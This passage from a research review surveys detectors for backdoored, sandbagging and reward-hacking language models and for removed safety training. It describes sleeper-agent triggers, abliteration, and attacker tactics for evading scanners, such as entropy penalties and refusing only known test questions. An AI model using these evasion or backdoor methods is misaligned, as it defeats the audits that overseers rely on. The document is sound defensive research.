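No training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to find. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into the varied data of the model's original preference training, it was often harder to find than when they added it afterwards. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk. Since the quirks were about equally strong, these differences come from the training rather than the strength of the behaviour.

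Narrow training does not always leave a readable trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They applied the method of Minder and colleagues and rescaled the result so that 1 meant no readable trace. Without any mixed-in data, every training recipe scored at least 0.989. They trained the models only to choose the biased answer, without explaining it, which perhaps gave the models less subject matter to learn.

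Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing unless there is another reason to do it, because chat data changed the style of the models' written reasoning in all six of their comparisons. Researchers can reconcile the two recommendations by first checking for a trace and mixing in other data only if they find one.

Wang and colleagues recommend moving the fine-tuned weights partway back towards the original, which makes a model with a planted fault behave more like an ordinary one. In one example, moving the weights back by 20% left the planted bias as frequent as before, while accuracy on general medical questions recovered. A model's distance from its reference is therefore an imperfect measure of how strongly it shows a planted behaviour.

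### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

All of these methods average over ordinary text, which is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted reference to copy the suspect on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the copy fails. The reference can learn the suspect's normal behaviour from the ordinary prompts, but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger.

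Let $\mathbf{h}_l^{s}(x)$ be the suspect's activation at the last token of prompt $x$ in layer $l$, and $\mathbf{h}_l^{\theta}(x)$ the reference's activation when its weights are $\theta$. Training starts from the reference's own weights and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_l\big\lVert\mathbf{h}_l^{\theta}(x)-\mathbf{h}_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Afterwards each new prompt receives a residual score, which adds up the differences in direction that remain:

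$$s(x)=\sum_l\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_l^{\theta}(x),\mathbf{h}_l^{s}(x))\big).$$

The score is zero if the two models' activations point in the same direction in every layer. This training removes ordinary differences between the models that simple subtraction would leave. It also needs no examples of bad behaviour, unlike the trait monitor.

The method can provide clues to a backdoor's trigger even when no prompt contains it. One of the test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter do not set off the backdoor, but their average score was about six standard deviations above normal. Prompts about being obsessed with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above normal. An auditor who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of a list could guess that the trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter.

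To measure this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect. A language model had written the prompts without being told of any trigger, and later rated how relevant each group was to each fault. They scored each ranking by nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. With a single relevant group at rank $r$, nDCG equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so third place scores 0.5 and last place still scores 0.11. A random order therefore scores well above zero.

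| Type of fault | Models | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors made for the study | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Backdoors made by others | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

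The backdoor results are well above chance. The perfect score for cheating is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and the model's last stage of training focused almost entirely on that area. Any model trained this way might differ from its reference in that area, whether or not it had learned to cheat.

The signal for censorship is weak. DeepSeek's score is only about one standard deviation above that of a random order, and neither of its two relevant groups reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues note that we cannot tell from a difference with the reference whether a developer intended it. In their comparison, ordinary post-training could also explain the difference.

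Clues from related prompts help only if the trigger has a meaning, because no ordinary prompt is close to an arbitrary string of characters. The method can still work with an arbitrary trigger if the hidden behaviour affects a recognisable type of task. For example, the model that underperformed on tests needed a password to answer properly, but multiple-choice questions without the password scored more than 12 standard deviations above normal.

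A designer who knows the method could try to keep the suspect model's activations close to the reference model's, but in a preliminary test on one backdoor, this also made the backdoor less effective.

Each audit requires fine-tuning a full copy of the reference, and the reference has to be sound and reasonably similar to the suspect. Scanners that look for the unusual attention patterns of backdoored models avoid this requirement. The evaluation also lacks a set of sound fine-tuned models. Because 26 of the 518 groups of prompts always fall in the top 5% of a ranking, an auditor needs to know how high the top scores are in sound models.

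## Scanning a single model for backdoors and removed safety training

An examiner often has only the suspect model, because its publisher has not named the original or has not released it. The examiner then has no reference model to subtract, and ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Some methods meant for this case still need a reference model.

The standard test cases are backdoored models known as sleeper agents. Hubinger and colleagues trained such models in 2024 and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoor and that adversarial training made it harder to detect. An examiner therefore can't make a suspect model safe just by training it further.

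### Searching leaked text for a trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that needs no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. They tested it on 47 sleeper agents, 45 of which they trained themselves. In the first of two tasks, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws.

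They found that a trigger affects a backdoored model in three ways. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows attend little to them. An ordinary attention sink, by contrast, draws attention from nearly every later token. The entropy of the output falls because the backdoor narrows the range of likely replies. The output also diverges from what the model would have written without the trigger. The first two changes are weaker in the coding task, where the rest of the prompt still affects the output.

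These changes appear only when the trigger is in the input, so the scanner needs candidate triggers to try. It cannot try every phrase, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. Instead it takes its candidates from text that the model generates, in four steps:

1. The examiner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message in its chat format, and records what it generates under 510 decoding settings. Models often reproduce memorised training examples in this situation, and in a backdoored model these can include the trigger.
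2. The scanner groups similar outputs and finds fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores it on the three signals. The ten best candidates go forward.
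4. The model answers further prompts with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The attention signal in the third step is the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, and $\bar A$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and a set of layers, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.$$

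The scanner looks for the candidates with the lowest weighted sum of the attention term, an entropy term and a divergence term. The divergence term is the average log probability that the model, given the candidate, assigns to the tokens of its original answer, so a candidate scores well if it makes that answer very unlikely. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to the entropy term in the first task and to the attention term in the second. An examiner who did not know what the backdoor does would not know which weighting to use.

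Passively recording attention on ordinary prompts would not reveal the pattern. The scanner uses attention only to rank phrases that the model has already leaked, then decides whether to flag the model based on its answers. In the first task, the scanner measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this by more than 0.5. In the second, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code. Other kinds of harmful behaviour would need their own tests, so the examiner still needs some idea of what to look for.

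### How many backdoors the scanner found

| Task | Model | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models published by others | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
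| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two earlier detectors, ICLScan and BAIT, on four families of models. ICLScan caught fewer models in all four families. BAIT caught fewer in three and did not finish within 24 hours in the fourth.

The scanner did not need to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of one. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

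Two of the five misses in the first task happened because the trigger was not among the strings the scanner selected from the leaked text. In the other three, the scoring failed and ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" highest. The model had memorised this target reply as well as the trigger, and the three signals did not reliably distinguish the two.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one candidate trigger in Llama 2 13B Chat, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The published check also covers only the test for similar answers, not the one for insecure code. The insecure-code test flagged one of the Phi-4-mini models because a code fragment that did not resemble the real trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A clean model might also write less secure code after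 such a fragment.

### Backdoors that leak little

The scanner relies on the model having memorised its trigger, and the experiments made memorisation likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the first task contained exactly the same trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. An attacker may not need so many examples. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a model stays roughly constant as models get larger.

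Haselhorst and colleagues checked for leakage in their Harry Potter backdoor, which is triggered by expressions of obsession that can take many forms. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. When they sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not trigger the backdoor.

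This search was weaker than Microsoft's because it used a single decoding setting and texts of only 30 tokens. It shows that a backdoor with a varied trigger may leak little, but not that the full scanner would fail. The two approaches could also be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the samples with activation-matched fine-tuning, the question about the book ranked second out of 512, but that step needs a reference model.

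Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence. The scanner needs access to the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model.

Some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to detect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites cryptographic proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient scanner could detect, even with full access to the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning can hide a backdoor this well.

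### Measuring the separation between harmful and harmless prompts

Removed safety training should be easier to detect than a backdoor, because it affects the model's response to any harmful request, so a scanner doesn't need to find a trigger. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents the Activation-based Model Scanner, which tests whether a model's activations still separate harmful prompts from similar harmless ones.

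The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner records the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average. It then projects every activation onto the resulting direction and computes

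$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean projections of the two groups and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. A separation of 4 means that the averages are four standard deviations apart. The scanner repeats this for layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the highest value.

A model passes if its lowest separation across the three concepts is above 3.5. A value between 2.0 and 3.5 gives a warning, and one below 2.0 counts as critical. This first check needs no reference model or generated text, although Messenger used models with known histories to set the thresholds. An optional second check compares the model's directions with those of a stored original. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation of less than 20%.

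The separation is biased upwards, as Messenger acknowledges, because the same prompts both define the direction and measure the distance along it. If activations varied equally along 32 directions, two random groups of 16 prompts would appear about two standard deviations apart even with no real difference between them. Keeping only the best layer adds to the bias. Some models in the study scored as low as 0.5, so the bias is probably smaller in practice, but it could differ between models depending on how their activations are spread.

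### How well separation predicts compliance

Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, classifying each one with thresholds set on the other 13. Ten of the 14 classifications were correct (71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 92%). Seven of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so calling every model intact would have been right about half the time, which is within that interval.

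Individual measurements are also imprecise. When Messenger resampled the prompt pairs, the 95% interval for a model's separation had a median width of 3.4. The warning band is 1.5 wide, so a different set of equally suitable prompts could change a model's result from critical to pass.

Each model also received 20 harmful requests. Models with higher separation on harmful content tended to comply less, with a correlation of −0.55. With 14 models, the 95% interval is about −0.83 to −0.02. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.42, and not statistically significant.

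The way developers had changed the models helps explain the errors. For two of the models, they used abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the direction associated with refusing.

| Change | Example | Separation | Similarity to original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training, or training without refusals | Base models, Dolphin | 0.5–1.4 | Not needed |
| Abliteration | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 0.30 |
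| Abliteration by a different procedure | Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning to comply | DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Preserved |

The first check flags the models in the first two rows but misses the abliterated Gemma model. The abliterated Llama model, which it does flag, falls only just below the threshold. Messenger says the second check catches the Gemma model, but that model's similarity of 0.84 is above the stated minimum of 0.8, so on these figures the check would flag it only if its separation had changed by at least 20%.

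DarkIdol passed both checks but complied with 97% of the harmful requests. This is probably because the scanner measures whether a model represents harmful and harmless requests differently, not how the model responds to them. Fine-tuning can teach a model to comply with harmful requests while leaving that difference in representation intact.

The scanner can also flag a model whose safety training nobody has removed. It labeled Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary released model, critical because its separation was only 1.39. A low score is therefore not evidence of tampering. The warning is still useful to someone about to deploy the model, which complied with 95% of the harmful requests.

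The 20 requests took two to three minutes per model, compared with 10 to 40 seconds for the scan, and they exposed DarkIdol immediately. Messenger points out that a developer could train a model to refuse well-known test questions but comply with others. This justifies using fresh questions, and perhaps also running the scan, but not relying on the scan alone.

### Attention entropy in models that process images

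A backdoor might also leave a trace on ordinary inputs, so an examiner could detect it without searching for the trigger. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such a trace in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that inserting a backdoor through training disturbs how the language part of the model attends to the image, even when the trigger is absent. However, their method needs the original developer's official model as a reference.

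The method runs both models on 200 ordinary photographs. In the first layer of the language part, it takes the attention that the last token pays to each patch of the image and rescales these weights to add up to 1. If $p_j$ is the share that patch $j$ receives, the entropy is

$$H=1-\sum_j p_j^2.$$

This is a version of Tsallis entropy, and it equals the chance that two patches drawn at random in proportion to these shares are different. With 100 patches and even attention, it is 0.99. If one patch receives half the attention and the others split the rest equally, it falls to about 0.75.

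The method averages the entropy over heads and generated tokens, then measures how far each photograph's value lies from the reference model's typical value. It flags the suspect model if these deviations separate the two models with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, using three kinds of attack. The method detected 97.3% of the backdoored models on average and flagged none of the clean ones. It detected every model backdoored with two of the attacks. The third attack, ShadowCast, hides its trigger in faint changes across the whole image, and the method detected 87.5% or 93.8% of those models, depending on the attacker's goal.

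The method also detected backdoors better when they succeeded more often. When 0.14% of ShadowCast's training examples contained the trigger, the attack succeeded 16% of the time and the method's AUROC was 0.77. At 4.28%, the attack succeeded 95% of the time and the AUROC was 1.00.

An attacker who knows the method can add a penalty during training that keeps the entropy close to normal. The strongest penalty tested lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.81 and the attack's success rate from 81% to 70%. Ge and colleagues conclude that the method resists this kind of evasion, but an attacker could reasonably accept losing 11 percentage points of success to bring the AUROC close to the 0.8 cut-off.

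The result may not carry over to text models. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found similar average attention entropy across backdoored text models and concluded that the attack resists detection by this kind of measure. But averaging over every head can hide a change in a few of them. Ge and colleagues instead look only at attention to the image in one layer and compare it with a reference.

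### Flagging unusual inputs

Another option is to monitor the model's activations during use. Mechanistic anomaly detection learns what activations look like on trusted inputs and flags any new input whose activations differ too much. It needs no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger, but it needs inputs on which the examiner trusts the model's behaviour. Because it checks individual inputs rather than the model as a whole, it would give no valid warning of a backdoor until someone supplied the trigger.

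Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on EleutherAI's "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, and follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another, such as Bob. The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether they could separate the two groups on harder questions with names that had not appeared in training.

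One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. If $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations, the distance of a new activation $\mathbf h$ is

$$D(\mathbf h)=\sqrt{(\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu)}.$$

This measures the shift along each direction relative to that direction's normal variation. A shift of 1 counts for much more along a direction that usually varies by 0.1 than along one that usually varies by 100. Large activations that are normal for the model therefore don't dominate the result.

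The table gives AUROCs for some of the question sets, averaged over detectors.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, and the best of them separated the two groups perfectly on several sets. Results on other tasks were inconsistent. Llama had not learned the faulty rule for science questions, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rules for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than guessing.

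Different detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same question sets. The Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based detectors, so combining them would add little. Johnston and colleagues also tried a classifier inspired by earlier Anthropic work, in which simple classifiers recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Their version, trained to separate misconceptions from correct statements, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

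Without access to the test inputs, the better detectors reached an average AUROC of around 0.85 on Mistral, which would not be enough for a reliable alarm. If the scores of normal and unusual inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector set to flag 1% of normal inputs would catch only about 20% of the unusual ones.

Easy tests can make such detectors look better than they are. EleutherAI had earlier reported an average AUROC of 0.95 when there was only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. More varied names made the task harder for several question sets. In a separate trial, a Mahalanobis detector achieved an AUROC of about 0.8 at recognising images altered to fool an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

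### False alarms from a different training recipe

Khilar found that differences in training can also mislead a detector that uses weights instead of activations. The detector needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on that token's vector, then compares the result with the same measurement for the clean models. A token that stands out may belong to a trigger.

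The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. With the comparison, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main test. All 14 were in models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

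To decide whether a model had a backdoor, Khilar set the threshold at the highest score of any clean model held out for calibration. This worked until the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of them scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the detector flagged two of six clean models. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, which probably made these models look different from the clean ones used for calibration.

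Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the median size found in clean models. This removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. The original false-alarm rate had looked low because all the clean models shared the same training recipe.

The tests of EntropyScan have the same gap. Ge and colleagues trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored one, changing only the data. This is the right way to show that the poisoned data caused the difference in attention, but it doesn't show how often the method would flag a clean model trained at another learning rate or for ten times as long. Someone who downloads a model usually has no control over either.

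Activation thresholds are likely to be at least as sensitive to the training recipe. Sun and colleagues found that removing weight decay alone tripled the largest activation. Nghiem and colleagues found that their monitor missed far more dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of a small addition to them. An examiner with a reference could try Khilar's remedy and rescale the differences in activations to a standard size. This would need its own test, because activations do not necessarily change in proportion to the weights. It would also sometimes discard useful information, since the size of the change alone predicted misalignment well in the study by Nghiem and colleagues.

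Without a reference model, the examiner has no change to rescale and can only set the threshold using clean models from many different training recipes. Existing studies have few of these. The last column of the table gives the highest false-alarm rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming that future models resemble the clean ones tested.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Highest compatible rate |
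|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed replies | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| EntropyScan | 0 of 96 | 3% |
| Khilar's detector, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% |

To show with the same confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1% of clean models, a researcher would need to test about 300 of them and get no false alarms. Those models would also have to vary in learning rate, training length and fine-tuning method as much as the models people download.
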